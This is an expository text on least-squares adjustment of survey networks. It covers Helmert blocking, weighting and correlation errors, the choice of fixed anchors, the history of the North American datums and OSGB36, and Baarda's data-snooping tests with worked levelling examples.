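The whole job took 3,800 seven-hour working days. Before the adjustment, the loops had closed to one part in 450,000 on average, and the worst to one part in 162,000. Adams's residuals imply a standard uncertainty of about 2.2 m in each coordinate for a section of average length, roughly 480 km. The crossing at Birch Point, in the far north-west, moved about 30 m in both latitude and longitude from its old piecemeal values. Its position then controlled the surveys of western Canada and Alaska. The adjustment became the basis of the North American Datum of 1927, although some distortions remained.

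### Helmert blocking

Helmert had devised another way to divide a network, and his method gives exactly the same answer as adjusting everything at once. The levelling example shows how it works. Suppose that one office has the measurements A–B and B–C, another has C–D and D–A, and a computing centre has the direct line A–C. The offices share only point C and the anchor. The first office eliminates B and reports a height of 108.00 m for C with weight ½, since two measurements lie between A and C. The second eliminates D and reports 107.88 m, also with weight ½. The centre adds its own 108.00 m with weight 1 and takes the weighted mean:

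(½ × 108.00 + ½ × 107.88 + 108.00) / 2 = 107.97 m

It sends this height back, and the offices use it to calculate B and D. They obtain 104.985 and 105.925 m, as before.

With several shared points, each office sends a matrix and a column of numbers. Let x₁ stand for the unknowns inside its block and x₂ for the shared ones. Its normal equations are

N₁₁x₁ + N₁₂x₂ = b₁

N₂₁x₁ + N₂₂x₂ = b₂

Solving the first for x₁ and substituting into the second leaves

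(N₂₂ − N₂₁N₁₁⁻¹N₁₂)x₂ = b₂ − N₂₁N₁₁⁻¹b₁

The centre adds up these reduced equations from all the blocks, solves for the shared unknowns and sends their values back to the blocks. The result is the same as adjusting all the measurements together, provided that measurements in different blocks have uncorrelated errors. Teunissen illustrates the method with a network across the Dutch–German border and points out that neither country has to reveal its original measurements. Geodesists used this method to readjust the European triangulation.

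The largest of these projects was the North American Datum of 1983. According to the National Geodetic Survey's *North American Datum of 1983* (1989), the adjustment combined 1,785,772 observations and had 928,735 unknowns. The unknowns included two coordinates for each of 266,436 stations, along with quantities such as the scale errors of groups of electronic distance instruments. The full matrix for that many unknowns had more than 860 billion entries, but almost all were zero because each observation involved only a few nearby stations.

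The agency divided the continental United States into 161 blocks and eliminated the interior unknowns of each. It then merged the blocks in pairs, eliminating more unknowns each time, until only those along the Canadian border remained. Canada reduced its own network to 953 border unknowns. The two countries combined their equations, and each country solved them separately as a check. Because the equations were not linear, the agency repeated the process three times, which took more than 940 hours of computer time.

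Blocking split up the arithmetic without approximating the solution, whereas the Bowie method changed the problem to make it small enough for people to solve. Both depended on the weights surveyors assigned to their measurements.

### Wrong weights

Least squares is unbiased with any fixed weights, as Teunissen shows, but it has the smallest variance only with the right ones. If a surveyor uses a weight matrix P₀ that is not the inverse of Σ, the estimate is x̂ = Hy, with

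H = (GᵀP₀G)⁻¹GᵀP₀

Its true covariance matrix is HΣHᵀ, but the computation will report (GᵀP₀G)⁻¹.

Suppose a surveyor measures one height twice, with standard uncertainties of 1 cm and 3 cm. The right weights are in the ratio 9 to 1 and give a mean with an uncertainty of 0.95 cm. With a ratio of 4 to 1, the uncertainty rises only to 1.00 cm. Adams could therefore scale his section lengths roughly from a map with little loss of accuracy. Equal weights, however, give an uncertainty of 1.58 cm, which is worse than using the first measurement alone. If the surveyor uses equal weights because he believes both measurements are good to 1 cm, he will also compute an uncertainty of 0.71 cm, less than half the true figure.

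A bad measurement does more damage when it is given too much weight. If the levelling crew thought the line D–A was accurate to 1 cm and the others to 2 cm, the adjusted height of D would be 105.896 m. That is 10.4 cm too low, but the stated uncertainty would be only 0.9 cm.

If all the weights are wrong by the same factor, the adjusted values stay the same, but their stated uncertainties and chi-squared change. If the crew had claimed 4 cm for every line instead of 2 cm, chi-squared would have been 3.4, a value exceeded by chance nearly one time in five. The heights would be just as wrong, but the crew would have had little reason to look for a fault. When surveyors are unsure of the relative accuracy of different types of measurement, they can estimate a separate variance for each type from the residuals. Snow devotes a chapter to this.

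### Ignored correlations

Gauss warned in his 1826 supplement that the theory requires independent observations. He wrote that if a surveyor calculates an angle by adding or subtracting measured angles, the adjustment should use the measured angles rather than the calculated one. Legendre had already accounted for this in 1805. Neighbouring arcs share a station, so an error in its latitude makes one arc too long and the next too short. He therefore wrote his equations for the latitudes themselves rather than the differences between them.

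Two neighbouring angles are correlated when an observer gets them by subtracting directions to three targets. If the directions have independent errors with variance σ², each angle has variance 2σ². The angles share the middle direction with opposite signs, so their covariance is −σ² and their sum has variance 2σ². Treating the angles as independent would give 4σ² and overstate the standard deviation of the sum by 41 per cent.

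Errors with a shared cause more often have the same sign, and ignoring them then makes the stated uncertainty too small. If n measurements of one quantity each have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With 100 measurements and a correlation of only 0.1, the standard uncertainty of the mean is 0.33σ. Treating the measurements as independent gives 0.10σ. The mean is still the best estimate, but its stated uncertainty is too small. The residuals do not reveal the understatement, because the shared part of the error moves all the measurements together. Their scatter would give an uncertainty of 0.095σ.

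Ignoring correlations can also change the adjusted values. Suppose the levelling crew closes loop ACD first and takes 4 cm from each of its three lines. Loop ABC, which had closed exactly, is now off by 4 cm. If the crew divides this equally among the three lines of that loop, A–C changes again and loop ACD is off by 1.3 cm. This happens because the crew has treated the lines as independent after the first step, although closing loop ACD reduced the variance of A–C to two-thirds of its original value and gave it a covariance of −⅓σ² with each of C–D and D–A. If the crew uses these figures in the second step, A–B and B–C each get −1.5 cm, A–C gets back 1 cm, and C–D and D–A each lose another 0.5 cm. The total corrections then equal the residuals of the full adjustment. The Dutch geodesist J. M. Tienstra developed this into a general method for adjusting a network in phases, which works only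 if the surveyor passes the full covariance matrix from one phase to the next.

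## Choosing what to hold fixed

In the levelling examples so far, the crew has held A at 100.00 m. It could instead have held another point, fixed the average height of all four points, or held several points at their old heights. Either of the first two choices only shifts every height by the same amount. Holding several old heights forces the adjusted measurements to agree with them, so an error in one can distort heights elsewhere.

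To separate the effect of a bad anchor from that of a bad measurement, suppose the crew has levelled the line from D to A again and obtained −6.00 m. All five measured differences are now free of error, and both loops close exactly. The crew still gives each difference a standard uncertainty σ of 2 cm.

### One anchor or an average

A minimal constraint fixes only the values that the measurements cannot determine, such as one height in a levelling network or four coordinates in a plane network of angles. If A is fixed at 100.00 m, the adjusted heights are 105.00 m for B, 108.00 m for C and 106.00 m for D, and every residual is zero. An error in A's fixed height would shift all these heights equally and leave the residuals at zero.

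Changing from one minimal constraint to another adds the same constant to every height. The height differences, the residuals and chi-squared stay the same. A misfit in a minimally constrained adjustment therefore cannot come from the constraint, so surveyors use these adjustments to test measurements. Before it computed the 1983 datum, the National Geodetic Survey ran one on each of about 5,000 survey projects to look for blunders, then discarded the resulting coordinates.

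The stated uncertainty of a single height depends on which height is held fixed. The standard uncertainty of D is 1.6 cm if the crew holds A fixed and 2.0 cm if it holds B, which has no direct line to D. The measurements are equally good in both cases, but the uncertainty is relative to a different starting point.

A free network treats all the points alike by fixing their average. Let x be the heights from any minimal constraint and x⁰ a set of older or approximate heights. The crew adds the same constant t to every x, where

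t = average of (x⁰ − x)

This value of t also minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the new and old heights. In a plane triangulation, the equivalent step fits two shifts, a rotation and a change of scale. In the levelling example, the variances of the four heights add up to σ² in a free network, 1.75σ² with A held fixed and 2.25σ² with B held fixed. No minimal constraint gives a smaller total than the free network.

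A free network is useful for monitoring ground movement when the surveyor does not know which points have stayed still. But because it holds the average height of the points fixed, it can misrepresent which points moved. If C alone sinks by 40 mm between two surveys, a free network shows C sinking by 30 mm and the other three points rising by 10 mm. The surveyor has to recognise that one large movement is more likely than three equal small ones, and average over only the stable points.

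### Several anchors

A new survey usually joins an older network at more than one point. If the surveyor holds all the old coordinates exactly, the new work agrees with existing maps along its edges, and random error builds up over shorter distances. This approach assumes that the old coordinates are much more accurate, relative to one another, than the new measurements.

The surveyor can instead treat each old coordinate as a measurement with its own uncertainty. If x⁰ contains the old values and P₀ their weights, with zeros for points that have no old value, the normal equations become

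(GᵀPG + P₀)x̂ = GᵀPy + P₀x⁰

Here x̂ includes the anchors, which can now move. Very large weights in P₀ give almost the same result as exact anchors. A single weighted anchor is a minimal constraint whatever its weight, because nothing else in the adjustment conflicts with its old value. If the old coordinates have correlated errors, P₀ must be the inverse of their full covariance matrix.

| Choice | What it assumes | When it suits |
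|---|---|---|
| Minimal constraint | Nothing about the accuracy of the anchor | Testing measurements |
| Free network | Old values are good enough on average to place the network | Monitoring movement, or fitting a new survey to an old map |
| Several exact anchors | Anchor errors are negligible | Adding detail to a much better survey |
| Several weighted anchors | The uncertainties and correlations of the anchors are realistic | Combining surveys of similar quality |

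### A wrong height for C

Suppose the crew holds A at its correct height of 100.00 m and takes the height of C from an old list, which has 108.50 m instead of 108.00 m. The measured difference from A to C is 8.00 m, but the fixed heights differ by 8.50 m. The adjustment has to add half a metre in total to the measured differences along every route from A to C.

B lies halfway along one route and D halfway along another, so each moves up by 0.25 m. The adjusted heights are 105.25 m for B and 106.25 m for D. If a further point E hangs from C by a single line, it moves by the full 0.50 m, and its measurement has no residual at all. For any point t, the shift is

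(error of C) × Vₜ꜀ / V꜀꜀

where V is the covariance matrix from the adjustment that holds only A. In the matrix given earlier for this network, the covariance of B and C is 0.25σ² and the variance of C is 0.5σ², so B moves by half the error of C.

The residuals are 0.25 m in size on the four lines through B and D, and 0.50 m on the line from A to C. That line connects the two anchors directly, so its residual must equal the whole disagreement, even though nothing is wrong with the measurement.

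The crew can tell that something is wrong, because chi-squared is 0.50 / 0.0004 = 1,250, with a redundancy of three. But if it trusts the anchors, it will blame the measurements. The obvious first step is to delete A–C. The other four residuals are then equal, so the crew has to arbitrarily pick one of those measurements to delete, and then another.

| Measurements used | Largest residual (m) | Chi-squared | Redundancy |
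|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.50 | 1,250 | 3 |
| Without A–C | 0.25 | 625 | 2 |
| Without A–C and A–B | 0.25 | 312.5 | 1 |
| Without A–C, A–B and D–A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every deletion improves the fit, and the last makes it perfect. Only B–C and C–D remain, so B is at 105.50 m and D at 106.50 m, each wrong by the full 0.50 m. If the crew had deleted B–C and C–D instead, B and D would have been right, but C would still be at 108.50 m. Either way, the crew discards three good measurements and keeps the bad anchor.

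The fit becomes perfect once no route connects A to C. In this network, that means deleting three measurements: A–C, either A–B or B–C, and either C–D or D–A. A dense network has many more routes between its anchors, and a crew that has to delete dozens of measurements to keep one old height has good reason to doubt that height.

The stated uncertainties are also misleading. The standard uncertainty of B is 1.4 cm when the crew holds both A and C fixed, compared with 1.6 cm when it holds only A. Fixing C makes B look slightly more accurate, although B's error is 25 cm.

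An anchor error of half a metre is easy to notice here because the measurements connect A and C to within 1.4 cm. If the errors are random, an anchor error has to reach about 2.8 cm before the misfit is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Anchors at the ends of long, weak chains are the hardest to check. On a single line of 60 steps, the measured difference between the ends has a standard uncertainty of 15.5 cm, so an anchor error of nearly 30 cm could be mistaken for random measurement error.

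Weights help only if they are realistic. If the crew gives each anchor a standard uncertainty of 2 cm, the adjustment raises A to 100.20 m and lowers C to 108.30 m, but B and D are still 0.25 m too high. The residual of A–C falls to 0.10 m, while each anchor moves by ten times its stated uncertainty, which at least draws the crew's attention to the anchors. If the crew had known that the old height of C was uncertain by 50 cm, all four heights would have come out within about a millimetre of the truth.

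### A third anchor

With two anchors, the crew can tell that the anchors disagree but not which one is wrong, because an error of −0.50 m in A would produce the same residuals as an error of +0.50 m in C.

Suppose the crew now obtains an independent height of 106.00 m for D. The measured differences agree with the heights of A and D, but C is 0.50 m too high relative to both. Holding all three heights fixed gives a chi-squared of 1,562.5. Releasing D lowers it to 1,250, releasing A lowers it to 1,000, and releasing C lowers it to zero, so C is the wrong anchor.

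The third anchor helps only if the crew uses it to find the fault. If the crew keeps holding all three anchors fixed, B still comes out 0.25 m too high. The residuals are a clue to the fault, because all three lines that meet at C have them and D–A has none.

The new height must also be independent of the other two. If an earlier surveyor had obtained D by levelling from the wrong height of C, the list would show 106.50 m for D. C and D would then agree with each other, and releasing A would give a perfect fit. The crew would therefore reject A, the only correct height of the three.

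When the old heights are used only to set the network's overall level, a wrong one does less harm. Suppose the old list has correct heights for A, B and D and 108.50 m for C. Matching the average of the new heights to the average of the old ones raises every new height by 12.5 cm and leaves the measured differences unchanged. C differs from the list by 37.5 cm and the others by 12.5 cm, so the wrong height still stands out.

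### The North American Datum of 1927

The 1927 adjustment of the American network fitted long arcs of triangulation together in very large loops. Over the next decades, surveyors filled in the loops. Whenever a new chain crossed a loop, the Coast and Geodetic Survey held the old points at both ends fixed, as it had done before 1927. Its successor, the National Geodetic Survey, regards this practice as the main cause of the distortions in the 1927 datum.

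Two points on opposite sides of a loop may be close together on the ground, but the old network connected them only by the long routes around the loop. In a simplified example, a loop has 60 sections, each with variance σ², and a new chain of five similar sections joins two points on opposite sides. The two old routes between the points have 30 sections each, so combining them gives a variance of 15σ² for the difference between the points. The new chain alone gives 5σ², and combining it with the old routes reduces the variance to 3.75σ².

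The typical discrepancy between the old and new values is √20σ, or about 4.5σ. In a full adjustment, the new chain would absorb a quarter of it and the old loop the rest. Holding the old points fixed puts the whole discrepancy into the new chain and leaves the variance of the two points' relative position at 15σ². The agency would have determined that relative position more precisely by ignoring the old network.

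The effect compounded as later surveys started from points in these strained chains and held them fixed in turn. The agency lacked the computing resources to work out how accurate the resulting coordinates were. It had designed the first-order surveys of 1927 for an accuracy of one part in 25,000, but the relative coordinates of some points were wrong by as much as one part in 15,000.

By the 1960s, ordinary surveyors could buy electronic distance meters and theodolites that read to one second. They sometimes found misclosures of a metre in 15 km between published points, too large to have come from their instruments or methods. Some refused to distort their work to fit the published values and used local datums instead, so many good surveys never became part of the national network. Others changed the published coordinates to suit their own data, which caused trouble where their surveys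 met their neighbours'.

The agency tried two remedies. It raised the minimum standard for new first-order triangulation to one part in 50,000, which made surveys more expensive but did not improve the old fixed points. Where a new survey fitted them very badly, the agency stopped holding them fixed and readjusted part of the surrounding network. This spread the distortion over a larger area, but it reappeared with the next survey. The readjusted areas grew, publication fell behind, and people began using preliminary coordinates, which contributed to lawsuits over land boundaries.

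When the agency adjusted the eastern half of the country, it meant to hold fixed a station of the United States–Canada boundary survey in northern Michigan. Shortly after finishing, it discovered that it had not done so, and that the station's latitude was off by about 10 m. It readjusted part of the network in Minnesota, Wisconsin and Michigan, but small effects remained elsewhere. The original adjustment had no internal fault, but its values disagreed with a position that both countries used.

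The 1983 datum replaced all the old coordinates by adjusting the observations together instead of fitting new observations to old points. Some positions changed by as much as 100 m. A formula can predict much of the change, which varied smoothly because the new datum used a different reference ellipsoid, the slightly flattened sphere on which geodesists compute positions. Removing the old distortions also moved points irregularly, by more than 15 m in some places, so users needed tables or maps of the differences to convert their coordinates.

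### Britain's eleven stations

Fixed edges also caused problems in Britain's first national network, the Principal Triangulation. Alexander Ross Clarke, the army engineer who adjusted it in the 1850s, divided it into 21 blocks and used the corrections from each solved block in the next. Ordnance Survey's *The History of the Retriangulation of Great Britain 1935-1962* (1967) reports that the last block, in Yorkshire, was surrounded by blocks already solved. When the agency readjusted this block in 1929 with different conditions at its edges, the directions of some lines changed by as much as 7 seconds of arc relative to others.

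For the new survey that began in 1935, the agency used seven larger blocks and generally fixed each along only one edge. It first adjusted the two blocks that covered southern, central and northern England, without using outside coordinates to control their shape. Eleven stations in these blocks stood exactly over stations of the Principal Triangulation, so the agency then chose the position, orientation and scale that made the new network fit their old coordinates as closely as possible.

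The starting scale came from one side of the old network, between Dunnose on the Isle of Wight and Beacon Hill in Wiltshire. At Great Whernside in Yorkshire, more than 350 km to the north, the new latitude differed from the old one by 5.7 m. A least-squares fit gave the four corrections that reduced such differences. The largest increased the scale by 15.4 parts per million, and another turned the network by half a second of arc. Afterwards the old and new positions of the stations agreed to within a metre.

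Greaves (2004), in *OSTN02*, an account of how the agency later linked these coordinates to satellite positioning, describes the 11 stations as held fixed at their old positions. But according to the official history, the agency fitted four numbers to the 11 stations together, without changing the shape of the network. The fit therefore worked like a free network adjustment whose datum is set by an average over selected points. It could give the whole country a wrong scale, but it could not stretch one region more than another.

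The resulting datum, OSGB36, is about 20 m too long over the length of Great Britain, or some 20 parts in a million. Later measurements showed that the error varies by region. In the late 1950s, surveyors began to check the scale with the Tellurometer, which measures distances with microwaves. According to Ordnance Survey, distances were too long by about 7 to 10 parts in a million in southern and central England and Wales, 20 to 30 in northern England, 30 to 40 in southern and central Scotland, and 15 on the north coast.

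If the constant part of the scale error is the 7 parts in a million found in southern England, it explains only about 7 m of the 20 m. The rest built up as the network spread north. Between southern England and south-west Scotland, the scale changed by 34 parts in a million, more than four times the probable error implied by the angle measurements. The triangle misclosures did not reveal this change, since 469 were positive, 450 were negative and they were normally distributed. The official history suggests that the narrow, irregular junction between the English and Scottish blocks may have distorted the Scottish one, or that observing conditions were worse in the mountains, but it does not settle on a cause. Greaves blames the scale errors on both the division into blocks and the reliance on the 11 stations, but only the division could explain why the errors varied from place to place.

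Using more old stations did not make the overall scale more accurate. The 11 stations all belonged to one old network, so averaging them could not remove errors that they shared. Every later block took its scale from the first two, so without the correction of 15 parts in a million, the whole country would have come out smaller by that proportion. The average error along its length would then have been only about 0 to 5 parts in a million, instead of the 15 to 20 given in the history. The smaller error would have been luck, because the single old side was too short by modern standards, which happened to offset errors farther north.

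### Hounslow Heath and the scale of OSGB36

Ordnance Survey's publications disagree about where this inherited scale came from. *National Grid and the OSGB36 TRF*, a guide to the coordinates used on British maps, traces it to one line on Hounslow Heath that William Roy measured with glass tubes in 1784. A page on the history of Ordnance Survey also gives this five-mile line as the basis of the Principal Triangulation. Greaves instead writes that the scale came from two bases measured with tapes.

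According to the official history, Clarke set the scale from a weighted mean of two bases, one on Salisbury Plain and one at Lough Foyle in Ireland. When he carried the Lough Foyle length through the triangles to Salisbury Plain, the computed length of the base there was one part in 93,000 shorter than the measured length. Roy's line at Hounslow Heath did not determine the final scale, but it was the survey's first base, which may explain why it replaced the other two in popular accounts.

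Surveyors measured the Salisbury Plain base with steel chains in 1794 and with Colby's compensation bars in 1849, so "taped" is also wrong. They had used Colby's bars at Lough Foyle too, so if Clarke relied on the 1849 measurement, his comparison could not reveal an error the bars introduced at both sites.

The guide then attributes the 20 m error in OSGB36 to the measurement on Hounslow Heath. This would be misleading even if the guide had named the right bases, because most of the error arose in the new triangulation.

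### Keeping coordinates or readjusting

Ordnance Survey knowingly accepted the scale error. In 1937 it measured a new base on the Ridgeway in Berkshire, with a standard error of about one part in 1.1 million, but did not use it to set the scale. The surveyors urgently needed coordinates to control more detailed work, and the agency wanted its new large-scale plans to agree with the old ones. In 1935 it knew of no practical use that required a more accurate scale.

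Martin Hotine, who directed the work, also doubted that new bases would improve the network, because enlarging a short base adds errors. At Lossiemouth in Scotland, the 1938 measurement of the base agreed with the 1909 measurement to one part in 620,000, but the two surveys that carried this length to the same long side disagreed by one part in 70,000. This is a reasonable argument against forcing a whole network to fit one base, but a weaker one for adopting the scale of an older network, which had its own errors.

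Hotine planned to remove the constant part of the error without changing the published coordinates, by redefining the size of the ellipsoid and the scale of the map projection to fit them. Physicists do something comparable when they fix a constant by definition and let other values change. But in 1950 the agency published projection tables based on the old ellipsoid, and the plan was no longer practical.

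For most map users, the error hardly matters. At 40 parts in a million, the length of a 1 km building site is wrong by 4 cm, and Greaves puts the accuracy of Ordnance Survey's most detailed maps at about half a metre. But a change of up to 20 m in the coordinates would affect every plan, pipeline record and database that uses them. The error matters to people who work over long distances, such as the scientists and military planners who needed accurate positions for satellites and missiles after the war.

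For them, the Oxford geodesist Guy Bomford provisionally readjusted the network with the new bases and astronomical azimuths. His adjustment moved Shetland about 10 m east and 11 m south relative to Herstmonceux in Sussex. Civilian maps kept their old coordinates, so each group could use the values that suited it.

Keeping old coordinates caused more problems in the United States, because the agency also used them to control new surveys. Before the 1960s, users mostly complained to the agency that it revised coordinates too often. Once they had better instruments, more and more of them complained that their surveys did not close.

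Readjustment was expensive, however. A federal review in 1973 estimated the cost at about $10.8 million, but the project took 12 years and cost about $37 million, according to the National Geodetic Survey. The adjustment itself accounted for less than a tenth of the cost, and the largest expense was putting old observations into a database and checking them.

*NADCON 5.0* (Smith and Bilich, 2017), the documentation for the agency's conversion software, lists several later versions of the 1983 datum, including national readjustments in 2007 and 2011. Each readjustment improved the coordinates but gave users another set to distinguish from the others. The software needed 44 transformations across nine regions. The agency had added datums and adjustments to its earlier programs inconsistently and with poor documentation, which left confusion about how to handle new ones.

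Since 2002, Ordnance Survey has kept the old coordinates on its maps but no longer uses them as fixed values. Satellite receivers now define accurate positions in a European reference system, and a table converts these to the coordinates on British maps. To build the table, surveyors took satellite measurements at old control points and compared the results with the published coordinates. The data included 3,279 such points and another 1,010 whose positions came from readjusting the old observations. The agency then interpolated the differences onto a 1 km grid.

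A simple shift, rotation and change of scale could not reproduce the uneven distortions of OSGB36. Greaves reports that even a fifth-order polynomial left a typical error of 0.16 m, when the agency wanted 0.1 m, and gave erratic results near the edges. The table therefore deliberately preserves the old distortions. Surveyors can keep a new survey in its correct shape in the European system and distort only the copy that has to match the map.

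This also reversed the roles of the old pillars and the new measurements. The satellite position and the conversion table now define a point's official coordinates, so the Ordnance Survey warns in its archive of pillar coordinates that the archived values no longer count as the true ones. The differences are normally too small to affect a map.

Continuing to publish flawed coordinates is therefore easier to defend than holding them fixed in new adjustments. Old points should control new work only if they are more accurate relative to one another than the new measurements, or if agreement at the boundary matters more than accuracy. Otherwise surveyors can adjust the new work freely, or with realistic weights on the old points, and then convert the result to the published system. Users still need to know which coordinates they have, because a distance calculated from British map coordinates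 will contain the old scale error.

An agency that publishes old coordinates can still readjust the network later, provided someone keeps the observations and can find the marks. The American agency could build the 1983 datum partly from 150 years of survey records. In Britain, many records of the older secondary triangulation had been lost by the 1930s, and surveyors could no longer identify enough of its stations. For one station, the only description was that "Mr. Brown", in the cottage at the foot of the hill, knew where the mark was.

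## Finding faulty measurements and faulty assumptions

When a minimally constrained adjustment fits badly, the fault lies in a measurement, in the stated uncertainties or in the equations that connect the measurements to the unknowns, and cannot lie in the anchors. Surveyors usually look for a faulty measurement first, most often by data snooping, a method from two publications of 1967 and 1968 by the Dutch geodesist Willem Baarda. Matsuoka, Klein and colleagues write in *A half century of Baarda's concept of reliability* that his theory has been standard practice in surveying over the five decades since.

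### How much of an error shows

Only part of an error in a measurement appears in that measurement's own residual. The rest passes into the adjusted value. If the errors are uncorrelated, the share that appears is the redundancy number

r = 1 − (variance of the adjusted value) / (variance of the measured value)

A measurement's redundancy number r runs from 0 to 1, and the redundancy numbers of all the measurements add up to the redundancy of the network. A single line to an outlying point has r = 0, so an error in it goes entirely into the point's height and leaves no residual. When r is close to 1, the other measurements determine the quantity well, and nearly the whole error appears in the residual.

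In the levelling network, the variance of an adjusted height difference is 0.5σ² for the line A–C and 0.625σ² for each of the other four lines. The redundancy number is therefore 1/2 for A–C and 3/8 for each of the others, and the five redundancy numbers add up to 2. The error of 0.12 m in D–A produced a residual of 3/8 × 0.12 = 0.045 m and left an error of 0.075 m in the adjusted difference.

A residual has variance rσ², so residuals of the same size can mean different things on different lines. Baarda divided each by its own standard deviation:

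w = v / (σ√r)

If the measurements contain only normally distributed random errors of the stated size, w follows the standard normal distribution. For correlated errors the general form is

wᵢ = (Pv)ᵢ / √(PQP)ᵢᵢ

where P is the weight matrix and Q the covariance matrix of the residuals.

### Data snooping

The procedure has four steps:

1. Adjust the network and compare chi-squared with the limit for its redundancy. If it is below the limit, accept the adjustment.
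2. If it is above, calculate w for every measurement and find the largest, ignoring signs. Baarda's usual critical value is 3.29, which a sound measurement exceeds one time in a thousand.
3. Look for a cause, such as a copying mistake in the field book. Correct the measurement, repeat it or remove it.
4. Adjust again, with new residuals and redundancy numbers, and continue until the network passes.

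Surveyors remove one measurement at a time because a single error also raises the scores of neighbouring measurements. They use a strict critical value because they run so many tests. Among the 1,785,772 observations of the 1983 American adjustment, a critical value of 3.29 would flag about 1,800 sound ones by chance, and a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 89,000.

For the levelling network, chi-squared is 13.5 and the 5 per cent limit for a redundancy of two is 5.99, so the crew goes on to the individual scores:

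| Line | Residual (m) | r | Score, ignoring sign | Chi-squared without this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | −0.015 | 3/8 | 1.22 | 12.0 |
| B–C | −0.015 | 3/8 | 1.22 | 12.0 |
| C–D | −0.045 | 3/8 | 3.67 | 0 |
| D–A | −0.045 | 3/8 | 3.67 | 0 |
| A–C | −0.030 | 1/2 | 2.12 | 9.0 |

Removing a measurement lowers chi-squared by exactly w², so removing the measurement with the largest score improves the fit most. In this network, two lines share the largest score.

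The global test is less sensitive to a single blunder than the individual tests. At the 0.1 per cent level, its limit would be 13.8 and the network would just pass, although two of its lines fail their individual tests at that level. Baarda therefore matched the limits of the global and individual tests so that an error of a given size would be equally likely to exceed either.

The scores also depend on σ. If the crew had estimated σ from the misfit, it would have got 5.2 cm instead of 2 cm, and the two highest scores would have dropped to 1.41. With a redundancy of two, no score calculated this way can exceed √2, however large the blunder. Such scores need their own critical values, and a surveyor can easily miss blunders by enlarging all the uncertainties before looking for them.

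### The smallest detectable error

An error of size ∇ moves the average value of w from zero to ∇√r/σ. For w to exceed 3.29 in 80 per cent of surveys, that average has to be 0.84 higher than the limit, at 4.13. The smallest detectable error is therefore

∇ = 4.13σ / √r

For D–A this is 4.13 × 0.02 / √(3/8) = 0.135 m. The actual error of 0.12 m is smaller, and with random errors in the other lines, the test would have detected it about 65 per cent of the time.

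Baarda used the term "internal reliability" for how easily errors in the measurements can be detected. External reliability is how much an error that just escapes detection would change the results. An unnoticed error of 13.5 cm in D–A would put D off by 8.4 cm, C by 3.4 cm and B by 1.7 cm, while the computed standard uncertainty of D would still be 1.6 cm. Both depend only on the layout and the stated uncertainties, so surveyors can calculate them before fieldwork.

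Reliability is different from precision. A single line levelled to within 1 mm gives an outlying point a precise height, but a mistyped digit in that line would go unnoticed.

Long loops make errors hard to detect. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen (2018), in *DIA-datasnooping and identifiability*, analyse two levelling loops that share one line, and the crew's network is the smallest network of this type. Their formulas give the following results when each loop has n lines in addition to the shared one:

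| n | r, unshared line | Smallest detectable error | r, shared line | Smallest detectable error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.375 | 6.7σ | 0.500 | 5.8σ |
| 10 | 0.092 | 13.6σ | 0.167 | 10.1σ |
| 100 | 0.010 | 41.5σ | 0.020 | 29.5σ |

The redundancy is two in every row, but it is spread over an increasing number of lines. With ten lines and σ = 2 cm, an error in an unshared line must reach 27 cm before the test can be expected to detect it.

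### Detected but not located

The crew knows that its network contains a fault, but C–D and D–A have the same score. These two lines are point D's only ties to the rest of the network, and they give different values for D. An error in either line has the same effect on the two misclosures, so more careful arithmetic would not show which line is wrong.

Zaminpardaz and Teunissen consider three responses to such a tie. The surveyor can measure both suspect lines again, declare that the survey has no acceptable solution, or allow for an error in both lines. They prove that allowing for both always leaves at least one unknown undetermined, but the survey may still give other results. If the crew drops C–D and D–A, it cannot determine the height of D but obtains the correct heights of 105.00 m for B and 108.00 m for C. If it drops only one of the two lines, the remaining measurements fit perfectly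 whichever line it chooses, but the height of D is 106.00 m in one case and 105.88 m in the other.

The same problem arises with distances. Suppose a surveyor locates a point by measuring its distance from four known stations, one due north of the point and another due south. The distances to these two determine only the north–south coordinate. The surveyor then cannot tell an error in the third distance from an error in the fourth, and dropping both leaves the east–west coordinate unknown.

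Zaminpardaz and Teunissen show that an error likely to be detected is not necessarily likely to be identified correctly. In their levelling network, two loops share a line. An error in that line is always easier to detect than an error of the same size in another line, because both loops check it. But when the error is small, surveyors are less likely to identify it correctly, because a little random error can make it look like a fault in only one loop.

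The crew can solve its problem by adding a third tie to D. If the crew levels the diagonal from B to D and gets the correct difference of +1.00 m, every line has r = 1/2. The score of D–A rises to 4.24, the four lines that share a point with it score 2.12, and B–C scores zero. The crew can now remove D–A with some confidence, and the remaining five lines fit perfectly.

### Several faults at once

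Data snooping assumes that only one measurement is wrong at a time, but two faults can cancel completely. In the original network without the diagonal, suppose the crew had measured −2.12 m from C to D as well as −5.88 m from D to A. Both routes would put D at 105.88 m and both loops would close exactly, but the height of D would be 12 cm too low.

With the diagonal in place, the same two faults leave a misfit, but in the wrong place:

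| Tie to D | Height it gives for D (m) | Score, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| From A (faulty) | 105.88 | 2.12 |
| From C (faulty) | 105.88 | 2.12 |
| From B (sound) | 106.00 | 4.24 |

If only one of the two ties were faulty, it would score 4.24. Because both are faulty and agree with each other, their scores fall by half, which statisticians call masking, and the sound tie fails the test, which they call swamping. If the crew follows the procedure, it removes the only correct tie to D and ends with a chi-squared of zero.

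Testing every possible combination of faults soon becomes impractical. A network with 100 measurements has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. More faults also use up the redundancy. In the original levelling network, removing any of nine of the ten possible pairs of lines leaves a perfect fit, so a perfect fit doesn't show which pair is faulty.

Surveyors have therefore used shortcuts. Kok, in *On Data Snooping and Multiple Outlier Testing*, a report for the National Geodetic Survey, treats Baarda's test as a special case of a more general test and adds a rule-of-thumb procedure for several simultaneous errors. *On evaluation of different methods for quality control of correlated observations* compares several methods on two satellite-positioning networks. It simulates 15,000 surveys for each network, with one, two or three errors of 3 to 9 standard deviations, and finds that all the methods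 have advantages and limitations.

Independent information about the cause of an error is often more useful than another test. If the field book shows that one observer levelled both C–D and D–A on the same afternoon, the crew has reason to suspect those two lines together.

### Robust estimation

Another approach is to limit the influence of measurements that fit badly instead of removing them. The statistician Peter Huber proposed keeping the full weight of any measurement whose residual is below some multiple k of its standard uncertainty, and multiplying the weight of the others by

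kσ / |v|

The surveyor adjusts the network, recalculates the weights from the new residuals and repeats until the results barely change. This amounts to minimising the squares of small residuals and the absolute sizes of large ones. Least absolute deviations, which Boscovich used with an extra condition in the 1750s, minimises the absolute sizes of all residuals.

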